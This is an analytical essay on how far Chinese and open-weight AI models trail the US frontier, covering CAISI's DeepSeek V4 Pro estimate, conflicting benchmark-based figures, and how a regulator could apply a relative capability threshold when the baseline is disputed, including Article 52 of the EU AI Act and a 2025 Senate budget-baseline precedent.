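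None of these methods shows when the trailing model will catch up with today's leader. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60. If that model had scored 70, GLM-5.2 would still have been 3.4 months behind at its own level, but its gap to the leader would have grown from 9 points to 19. A rule with a margin in months can therefore miss a sudden leap by the leader that a margin in points would register.

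### Which figures conflict

Several other published figures seemed to contradict CAISI's. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing the same score. The scores were usually set 5 percentage points apart. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) summarised the Index's finding as China having largely erased the American lead.

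| Publisher | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 3 to 6 months | V4 Pro with leading closed models |
| CAISI | about 8 months | V4 Pro with leading released American models |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Chinese models with American ones since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | open-weight models with closed ones since January 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones | open-weight models with closed ones |
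| Stanford's AI Index | 2.7 per cent | best Chinese model with best American one |

The Stanford figure doesn't conflict with any of the others, because it measures a difference in scores, not a length of time. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both got 96 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, although CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind overall. A percentage gap also depends heavily on the test. In October, a Bloomberg analyst put the gap at a record low of 3 per cent, based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4 (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). Weeks later, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 28 per cent on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

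Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is also consistent with CAISI's eight. It is an average over several years in which the lag ranged from four to 14 months, so a particular model could easily be eight months behind. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls even DeepSeek's figure "broadly consistent" with a seven-month American lead.

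DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap covers only "standard reasoning benchmarks", according to the full passage, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. On those benchmarks, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4. CAISI's figure also covers hacking and software work. CAISI thought DeepSeek's published scores put V4 Pro level with models only two months old, a smaller gap than DeepSeek itself claimed. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes the gap as feeling larger than DeepSeek had admitted.

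CAISI's estimate of eight months conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate of four months for open-weight models. V4 Pro was one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, so the two estimates measure much the same gap. Part of the conflict comes from converting points to months, since Epoch AI's 8-point gap would equal more than six months at the usual pace. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of tests. The difference between "Chinese" and "open-weight" doesn't explain the conflict, because when *How far behind are open models* counted only Chinese open-weight models, the results hardly changed for the period since July 2024.

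### What happens without the private tests

Outsiders can't repeat CAISI's work on PortBench because they don't have the questions and, at the time of the report, had no detailed description of them. A mistake in the scoring could go unnoticed, as the errors in FrontierMath did. But CAISI's scores allow a rough check of how much the private tests matter. Except in the last row, the table averages the percentages using CAISI's equal weights for the five domains.

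| Benchmarks included | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 20.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Without the two held-out tests | 13.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Without the held-out tests and hacking | 4.8 points | 0.6 points |
| All nine, each benchmark weighted equally | 14.4 points | 4.8 points |

Dropping the private tests removes a third of the gap to GPT-5.5 and about half of the gap to Opus 4.6. Dropping the hacking test as well leaves V4 Pro nearly level with Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. That agrees with CAISI's reading of the scores DeepSeek published. These averages can't be converted into months because they don't account for the difficulty of each question, but they show that the dispute is mostly about three of the nine tests.

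CAISI replies to the complaint about secrecy that private questions guard against contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers in training. *How far behind are open models* supports this concern, finding that open-weight models lagged almost twice as far on private benchmarks as on public ones. It suggests that the models' developers fail to filter out benchmark questions, train towards the tests, or both.

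But CAISI's scores don't show that DeepSeek trained towards the public tests. V4 Pro dropped from 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified to 44 on PortBench, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 73 to 41. Either both companies trained towards the public test, or PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones better. Every model in the table got at least 90 per cent on the public mathematics tests, so those tests hardly separate the models. The small gap that remains when the hard tests are left out is therefore weak evidence that V4 Pro had caught up.

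A test can also be private for one company and not for another. To test a closed model, outsiders normally have to send the questions to its developer's servers. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it rented and controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. If American companies had learned anything from earlier tests on ARC-AGI-2, their models would have an undeserved advantage. *How far behind are open models* notes this risk for the ARC tests and for FrontierMath, where OpenAI had access to many of the problems. In both cases, such an advantage would make the gap look too large.

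### The choice of domains

Weighting the domains equally gave a fifth of the total to the single hacking test and another fifth to the single set of abstract puzzles, while the three mathematics tests, where V4 Pro did well, shared a fifth. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally instead shrinks the gap to GPT-5.5 from 20.0 points to 14.4. The hacking score is also less reliable because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the full result.

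In CAISI's defence, it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked those on which V4 Pro did badly, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. A different list could still have narrowed or widened the gap. In the scores DeepSeek reported, which handyai collects in *Model Drop*, V4 Pro beat every other listed model on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, so adding that test would have narrowed the gap. Adding a test of factual knowledge would have widened it, because V4 Pro got 57.9 per cent, against 75.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

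An agency worried about cyberattacks could defend giving hacking a fifth of the total, but a fifth is far too much for a company choosing a model to summarise documents.

### Uneven elicitation

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro scored 80.6 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, but CAISI measured 74, so CAISI may have understated the model's ability. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to report lower scores on this benchmark than other testers, probably because of its prompts, software and token budget. If the same settings lowered the American models' scores by as much, the gap between them and V4 Pro would be unaffected. A comment on *How far behind are open models* offers some evidence that CAISI's settings did lower an American model's score on ARC-AGI-2, where CAISI gave GPT-5.5 79 per cent and ARC Prize gave it 85. However, CAISI calculates its average differently, and the comment gives no official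 ARC Prize score for V4 Pro.

CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced its result on GPQA-Diamond, so a serious error in running the model is unlikely. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and token budget, but that budget may have put V4 Pro at a disadvantage. DeepSeek attributes the model's best reasoning results partly to longer reasoning, and a model that writes more uses up a fixed budget sooner. Running each model with several budgets would show whether this mattered.

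CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a small change in testing can affect scores. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI also tested American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so the scores overstate what an ordinary customer can get from those models.

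Outside testers often rent access to open-weight models from hosting companies, some of which run the models with subtle faults. Those faults would lower the models' scores and exaggerate the lag. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself.

### An American agency grading a Chinese rival

CAISI's parent department also restricts exports of AI chips to China, and a long lag would suggest that those restrictions work. But a short lag would help people who want fewer rules for American developers, so it isn't clear which result the government would prefer. The agency's tone has sometimes invited suspicion. It announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks", and reported that they lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption (CAISI).

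The V4 Pro report is less one-sided. It found the model cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, although that was the only American model in the cost comparison. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 probably more resistant than other open-weight models to attacks that hijack an AI agent. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is close to those from sources with no obvious reason to please the US government. Epoch AI estimated seven months, and *How far behind are open models* found eight to ten months on private tests. CAISI's estimate could still be biased by a month or two, and ruling that out would require giving outsiders access to the questions and the models' answers.

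### The same pattern in other reports

CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found large gaps on multi-step tasks and small ones on question answering. On Cybench, a hacking test, the model scored 40.0 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. On MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3 and GPT-5 scored 89.8 (CAISI). The evaluation used mostly well-known public benchmarks and did not give a lag in months. Public tests, as well as private ones, therefore show Chinese models behind.

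GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, repeated the dispute over V4 Pro on a smaller scale. Z.ai claimed that its coding ability lay between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, while the Artificial Analysis index had matched it to GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. In hacking, CAISI matched it to Opus 4.6, which was about four months old, so hacking was no longer the area where a Chinese model trailed furthest. CAISI had also dropped the abstract puzzles by then, so the fall in its estimate of the overall lag, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, may partly reflect a different set of tests.

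In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said it had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models trail the US frontier by six to eight months, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

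The British and American institutes tested only Kimi K3's hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20. The institutes called these results preliminary and based K3's overall hacking score on a single public benchmark. K3 could be both third in general ability and well behind in hacking. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth on the index (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)).

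Epoch AI's later work moved closer to CAISI's figure, at least for hacking. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones in that field by six to seven months. A year earlier, Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap had been three months.

### What more data could settle

A modest amount of testing could answer several of the factual questions in the dispute. ARC Prize could run V4 Pro on its own puzzles and let outsiders compare the score with the one CAISI reported. CAISI could let a second laboratory run PortBench under confidentiality, then publish the questions once it had replaced them. To test for contamination, someone could write new questions as difficult as those in a public benchmark. If V4 Pro did much worse on the new questions and the American models did not, DeepSeek's public scores would be inflated. Testing every model with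 both its developer's preferred tools and CAISI's would show how much elicitation contributed to the measured gap.

Estimators must choose how much hacking should count compared with mathematics, whether to measure a lag from a model's announcement or its release, and whether to convert points into months with a trend line or the nearest matching model. These choices depend on what the estimate is for, and testing cannot settle them. Even with perfect data, one estimator could report a lag of four months and another six for the same 8-point gap.

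People also disagree about how much of a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely, and none had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that benchmarks have consistently shown Chinese models behind, but that fears about China's talent, electricity and data sustain the belief that China is catching up. Whether V4 Pro was four or eight months behind matters little to someone who wants the largest possible lead.

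## What a rule can do while the baseline is disputed

Epoch AI and CAISI could leave their disagreement about V4 Pro unresolved because no company's legal duties depended on the answer. A regulator applying a relative threshold can't, because a developer must either have duties or not on the day it launches a model, even if the estimators need another six months to agree. The rule therefore has to specify in advance how to settle a dispute and what applies in the meantime.

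### Four kinds of dispute

People can disagree about what the baseline means, what the test results are, how to turn those results into a figure, or who gets to decide.

| Kind of dispute | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does a model join the frontier when its developer announces it or when it goes on sale? | The legislature or regulator clarifies the rule |
| Data | Did V4 Pro score 74 or 80.6 per cent on a programming test? | A third laboratory repeats the test |
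| Method | Should a lag in months come from a trend line or from the nearest matching model? | The estimator commits to a method before the scores come in |
| Authority | Whose figure counts when two estimators differ? | The law names an estimator, or a court decides |

The wrong remedy for a disagreement wastes time or does harm. Two laboratories could spend months retesting o3 when they disagree about whether to date it from December or April. A minister who settles a disagreement about test scores by decree will probably get the number wrong.

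Estimators can find the source of a disagreement by swapping data. If Epoch AI's method gave a lag of about four months on CAISI's scores, the main cause of the disagreement would be the difference in method. If the lag stayed near eight months, the main cause would be the scores.

Most disputes involve several kinds of disagreement, and the order in which people settle them matters. Someone needs the authority to decide before anything else can be final. The definition should come next, because it determines which models to test. The method should follow, so that nobody can choose it for the result it gives.

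### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Even when everyone accepts the estimate, it may be too imprecise to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Suppose the threshold is 160, a model's estimated score is 158, and the standard error, the typical size of an error, is 2 points. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the model's true score is above 160 is about 16 per cent.

Whether 16 per cent is enough depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and F the cost of a false alarm, which means imposing duties on a model that didn't need them. The rule should apply when

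p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, equivalently, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing a dangerous model costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the rule should apply above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. It therefore applies to this model, although the best estimate puts the model below the threshold. If a false alarm costs $1 million, leaving the model alone has an expected cost of $1.6 million, compared with $0.84 million for applying the rule.

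| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of a false alarm | Rule applies above a chance of | Lowest estimate at which it applies | Does it apply at 158? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 160.9 | no |
| 1 | 50% | 160.0 | no |
| 5 | 17% | 158.1 | no |
| 10 | 9% | 157.3 | yes |
| 30 | 3% | 156.3 | yes |
| 100 | 1% | 155.3 | yes |

For a model at 158, the answer changes when the ratio passes 5.3. No test can show whether the right ratio is 5 or 10. Like the margin, the ratio is a policy choice, so elected officials, or a regulator who answers to them, should set it before they know which models it will affect. A regulator who applies the rule to every estimate above 160 is using a ratio of 1, even if she never mentions it, because she treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

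The ratio should be lower for duties that cost the developer more. If it were 100 for notification, 10 for an outside test and 2 for a delay, the duties would begin at chances of 1, 9 and 33 per cent respectively. The developer of the model at 158 would have to notify the regulator and submit to a test, but could launch on time.

The outside test might then free the developer from that duty. If more testing confirmed the score of 158 and cut the standard error to 1 point, the chance that the model was above 160 would drop to about 2 per cent. A high ratio therefore gives developers near the threshold a reason to help the estimator measure accurately.

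With a relative threshold, an error in the leader's score matters too. Suppose the threshold is 160 because the leader scored 168 and the margin is 8. If the leader's score also has a standard error of 2, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is 2.8, and the chance that the model belongs above the threshold rises from 16 to 24 per cent.

The calculation is crude. It treats a model scoring 159.9 as harmless and one scoring 160.1 as dangerous, and it ignores everything except the score. An estimator who knew that the developer had used very little compute might reasonably put the chance below 16 per cent. The calculation is useful mainly because officials must state how they weigh the two mistakes in order to use it.

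### Combining rival estimates

When estimators disagree about the same quantity, a rule can combine their figures by taking the mean or the median (the middle figure). Suppose three bodies estimate that a model lags the frontier by 4, 7 and 8 months, and a rule covers every model less than 8 months behind. The mean is 6.3 months and the median is 7, so the rule applies either way. Now suppose the third body raises its estimate from 8 to 14 to free the developer from its duties. The mean rises to 8.3, so the rule would no longer apply if it used the mean, but it would still apply if it used the median, which stays at 7.

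When every estimator is honest, the median is slightly less accurate than the mean because it uses less of the information. If three independent estimators are each typically wrong by 2 months, their mean is typically wrong by about 1.2 months and their median by about 1.3. That small loss of accuracy is worth accepting for protection against one dishonest estimator.

One dishonest body out of three can still move the median anywhere between the other two bodies' figures, though not outside them. If the honest figures are 4 and 8, it can set the median to any value from 4 to 8.

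The median fails when most of the estimators make the same mistake. Suppose the bodies that reported 7 and 8 months both rely on one private test, and a fault in it adds six months to each figure. The estimates become 4, 13 and 14, and the median rises from 7 to 13, which is worse than the mean of 10.3. Two bodies that feared losing the same donor could also skew their estimates in the same direction. A company could also shift the median by paying for new estimators. If two more bodies joined and both reported 4 months, the five figures would be 4, 4, 4, 7 and 8, and the median would fall to 4.

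A rule that uses a median needs to specify who may contribute estimates, and should count organizations that share most of their data or funding as one. It also has to ensure that the estimates measure the same thing. The published lags for Chinese and open-weight models included figures of 4, 7 and 8 months, but two of these came from Epoch AI and compared different groups of models, so a median of the three would hide a disagreement about definition.

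### What applies in the meantime

The simplest interim rule is to keep the last agreed value. Suppose everyone had accepted 167 as the leader's score, and the estimators now disagree about whether a new model has raised it to 171. With a margin of 8 points, the threshold stays at 159 instead of rising to 163, so the developer of a model at 162 keeps its duties until the dispute ends. This errs on the strict side, which makes sense when leniency could have irreversible results, such as the release of an open-weight model that nobody can recall. A regulator can still cancel an inspection that turns out to be unnecessary.

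Keeping the old value during a dispute also gives anyone who wants strict rules a reason to prolong it, because the threshold falls further behind the frontier every month. If the frontier rises 15 points a year, the threshold will be 7.5 points too low after six months. The old value should therefore expire. After two quarters without agreement, for example, the median of the rival estimates could take effect automatically.

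A fixed threshold can work as a floor under the relative one. A developer then has duties if its model is within 8 points of the best or above a fixed score, so the lower threshold applies. If the fixed score is 160, the developer of the model at 162 has duties whether the leader scored 167 or 171, and the dispute no longer matters to it. But once the leader passes 168, which would take less than a month at the usual pace, the relative threshold is above 160 and has no further effect. A fixed score of 175 would keep the relative threshold in effect for about 13 months. It wouldn't settle the dispute about the model at 162, but no error in the baseline could exempt a model above 175. Drafters have to decide which of these purposes the floor should serve.

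If the estimator updates the baseline every quarter, it can correct a faulty test at the next update. A change of method deserves more notice, so the estimator could publish figures under both the old and the new method for one quarter. Developers could then see how the change would affect them and object before it took effect. An exception for very large errors would be sensible, as long as the rule defines "very large" in advance.

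### Burden of proof and appeals

The outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is 160, the standard error is 2 and the rule requires 95 per cent confidence. A regulator who has to prove that a model is above the threshold needs an estimate of at least 163.3. A developer who has to prove that it is below needs an estimate of 156.7 or less. If the estimate falls between those scores, the side with the burden of proof loses. The gap of 6.6 points equals about five months of progress.

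The burden of proof implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Requiring the developer to be 95 per cent sure implies that a miss is 19 times as bad, and requiring it of the regulator implies the reverse. The burden of proof also determines who gains from poor measurement. If it fell on the regulator and the standard error doubled to 4, the regulator would need an estimate of 166.6, so a developer near the threshold would have good reason to make its model hard to test.

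It makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever can produce the evidence. A developer should therefore have to justify its own model's score. But it can't prove what a competitor's model can do, so the estimator should have to justify the leader's score.

In the earlier example, a record-holder kept its duties for only about 28 weeks before the frontier moved 8 points past it. If an appeal suspended those duties for seven months, the developer could avoid them entirely even if it lost. Duties that take little effort, such as notification, should therefore continue during an appeal. But an appeal against a ban on release needs a decision within weeks, because a company that wins after seven months may have lost most of the model's commercial value.

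A technical panel could rule on questions of data and method. Judges are badly placed to decide whether a leading model scored 167 or 171, but they can decide what the law means by "frontier", who has authority to estimate it, and whether the estimator followed its published method. Court rulings may come too late for the model in question, but they would settle the point for later models.

An appeal about the leader's score also affects every developer near the threshold. The developer of the model at 162 would argue that the leader's score is 171, and developers of other models just above 159 would support that claim. The estimator might be the only one defending 167, so other researchers should be allowed to submit evidence.

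### Article 52 of the AI Act

The EU already has a procedure for contesting whether a model poses systemic risk, a status that the AI Act ties to the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider sends a notification after its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, normally by passing the compute threshold. The provider can attach arguments, which must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

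If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the model counts as posing systemic risk, so real doubt counts against the provider. The Article doesn't specify how confident the Commission must be, when it must answer, or whether the provider's duties apply in the meantime.

Under Article 52, providers can later request a reassessment only for models that the Commission itself designated, so a provider that notified the Commission and had its arguments rejected has no such right. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and the provider must wait at least six months before making it.

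Suppose the Commission designates a model on 1 January. The provider can ask for a reassessment on 1 July, when the frontier will have risen about 7.5 points. The Commission "may" reassess the model but doesn't have to. If it does so and confirms the designation on 1 October, the provider can ask again the following April, when the frontier will be about 19 points above its level at the original designation.

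A stronger competitor launched in the meantime would arguably be a new reason. A faulty benchmark is harder to classify. If a test that the Commission relied on in January contained errors that researchers found only in May, the Commission could answer that the errors were not a new reason because they had existed all along. The provider could have asked the EU's courts to annul the original decision, but the usual time limit for that is two months. A mistake discovered in the fifth month could therefore leave the provider without either remedy. The Commission could avoid this by treating the discovery of an error as a new reason.

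Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. But readers can't tell from such a list how often providers contest their models' status. The list wouldn't distinguish models whose providers argued and lost from those whose providers never argued, and it would omit models whose providers won. If the Commission also published a short summary of each decision, other companies could see which arguments work, and outsiders could check that it treats similar models alike.

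### How the Senate replaced a budget baseline

A legislature can also set an estimator's baseline aside and use its own. The US Senate did this in June 2025, when its Republican majority wanted to make permanent the 2017 tax cuts, which were due to expire at the end of the year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to build its baseline on assumptions set by law, so it assumed that the cuts would expire, and extending them would count as adding to the deficit. Republicans preferred a "current-policy" baseline, which assumed that the cuts would continue, so extending them would count as costing nothing.

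The choice affected whether the bill could pass. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Congress's budget resolution for that year, *H. Con. Res. 14*, allowed the Senate Finance Committee's part of the bill to add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Senate's Byrd Rule was an obstacle to anything that raised deficits after those ten years.

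CBO director Phillip Swagel reported in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) that the Finance Committee's part of the Senate bill would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits on the usual baseline and also raise later deficits, but would do neither on the Senate's baseline. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives the totals under both baselines for the whole Senate bill, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) does so for the final law.

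| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | CBO's usual baseline | Senate's current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Committee's part | nearly $3.5 trillion added | $0.3 trillion saved |
| Whole Senate bill | nearly $3.3 trillion added | $508 billion saved |
| Final law | nearly $3.4 trillion added | $366 billion saved |

Republicans based their claim of authority mainly on section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, under which Congress determines spending and revenue levels "on the basis of estimates made by the Committee on the Budget" (Justia, *Determinations and points of order*, 2018). A spokesperson for the Senate committee told Deseret News (2025) that this let its chairman, Lindsey Graham, set the baseline. The quoted sentence mentions the committee's estimates but not baselines. The budget resolution supported Graham more specifically by letting him adjust budget levels for bills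 that used "more realistic assumptions regarding current tax policy". According to Roll Call (2025), Republicans also cited a 2022 report by the staff of Bernie Sanders, then the committee's chairman, which said that the chair "makes the call on questions of numbers".

Democrats objected that nobody had used such a baseline in reconciliation before, and that the bill used the usual baseline for most other provisions. The Republican leader, John Thune, replied in the Congressional Record (2025) that President Obama's administration had used a current-policy baseline in 2012 to make earlier tax cuts permanent. Both points have some force, since the method was not new but the Senate had not used it before to satisfy these limits.

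Democrats had wanted to discuss the question with the Senate's parliamentarian, its non-partisan adviser on procedure, but Republicans refused to attend a meeting, according to The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*. Graham said the parliamentarian had already told them that the decision was his. The senator presiding over the debate, also a Republican, then ruled that he would uphold a budgetary objection to the bill only if Graham agreed with it. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, appealed to the full Senate and lost by 53 votes to 47, according to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies*. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Monday, June 30th, 2025* (2025) records that the bill passed by 51 to 50, with the vice-president's vote.

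CBO kept its own baseline throughout. When CBO (2025) published the estimate on the Senate's baseline, it noted that the committee's chairman had adjusted the baseline for 26 provisions of the 2017 tax law. A day later, it published the bill's cost on the usual baseline. After the bill became law, CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) again used the January baseline, and in August CBO (2025) cited that estimate when it explained whether the law would trigger automatic spending cuts.

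The dispute was over how to define the baseline and who had the authority to set it, with hardly any disagreement about data. Congress's own non-partisan staff produced both sets of figures, and nobody had to falsify anything, whereas Argentina's government had falsified its official figure. Anyone could see that the two baselines differed by about $3.8 trillion on the Senate bill, and why. But CBO's openness did not change the outcome, because the Senate's procedure followed the chairman's figure.

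Legislators could do something similar with an AI baseline. Suppose the best released model scores 167, and a majority decides that the frontier should include a model expected next spring and forecast to score 175. If the threshold is set 8 points below the baseline, it rises from 159 to 167, and every developer except the leader loses its duties. The legislature may be entitled to make that change, but the law could make it harder to do so for one company's benefit. It could require a supermajority, delay the change until the next scheduled revision, and require the estimator to keep publishing the baseline under the old definition.

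### Two countries with no common authority

The Senate could end its dispute with a vote, but two governments that disagree about the frontier have no common legislature or court, so each can bind only its own companies.

Parties that dispute the baseline could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on a fixed threshold. They would still have to score each model, but they wouldn't have to agree on who was in the lead or by how much. However, they would have to renegotiate the threshold whenever it went out of date.

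If the governments prefer a relative threshold, they need a way to combine two national estimates of the best model's score. Suppose Country A has the leading model and Country B has a company whose model scores 162. Both countries have agreed to impose duties on models within 8 points of the best. A's estimator gives the leader 167 and B's gives it 171, which would exempt B's company. The governments could agree to use the lower figure until both accept a higher one. B then couldn't exempt its companies by exaggerating A's lead.

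Country A could abuse that arrangement by understating its own model's score to keep country B's companies under duties. The shared baseline should therefore include only models that both countries can test. Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because neither country needs the other's permission to run them.

A third estimator that both governments accept would make the median useful. If A claims that B's best model is 12 months behind, B claims 4 and the third estimator finds 7, the median is 7, and neither government can change it by exaggerating further in the same direction. The main dispute then becomes who the third estimator should be. Each government could propose several candidates and strike the ones it distrusts from the other's list.

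The two countries could also each write half of the test questions and keep them secret until both had finished. Suppose A's model scored 80 on A's questions and 60 on B's, while B's model scored 60 on A's questions and 80 on B's. Both would average 70, and the separate scores would show how far each country's questions favoured its own model. For closed models, observers from both countries could watch the tests at the developer's offices without receiving a copy of the weights.

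Neither government could force the other to comply, so each would want to be able to stop complying if the other cheated. Duties such as testing and notification suit this better than permanent restrictions because a government can suspend them quickly. The agreement could also run for one quarter at a time and renew only after both sides had published their test results, so a government that caught the other cheating would be bound for three months at most.
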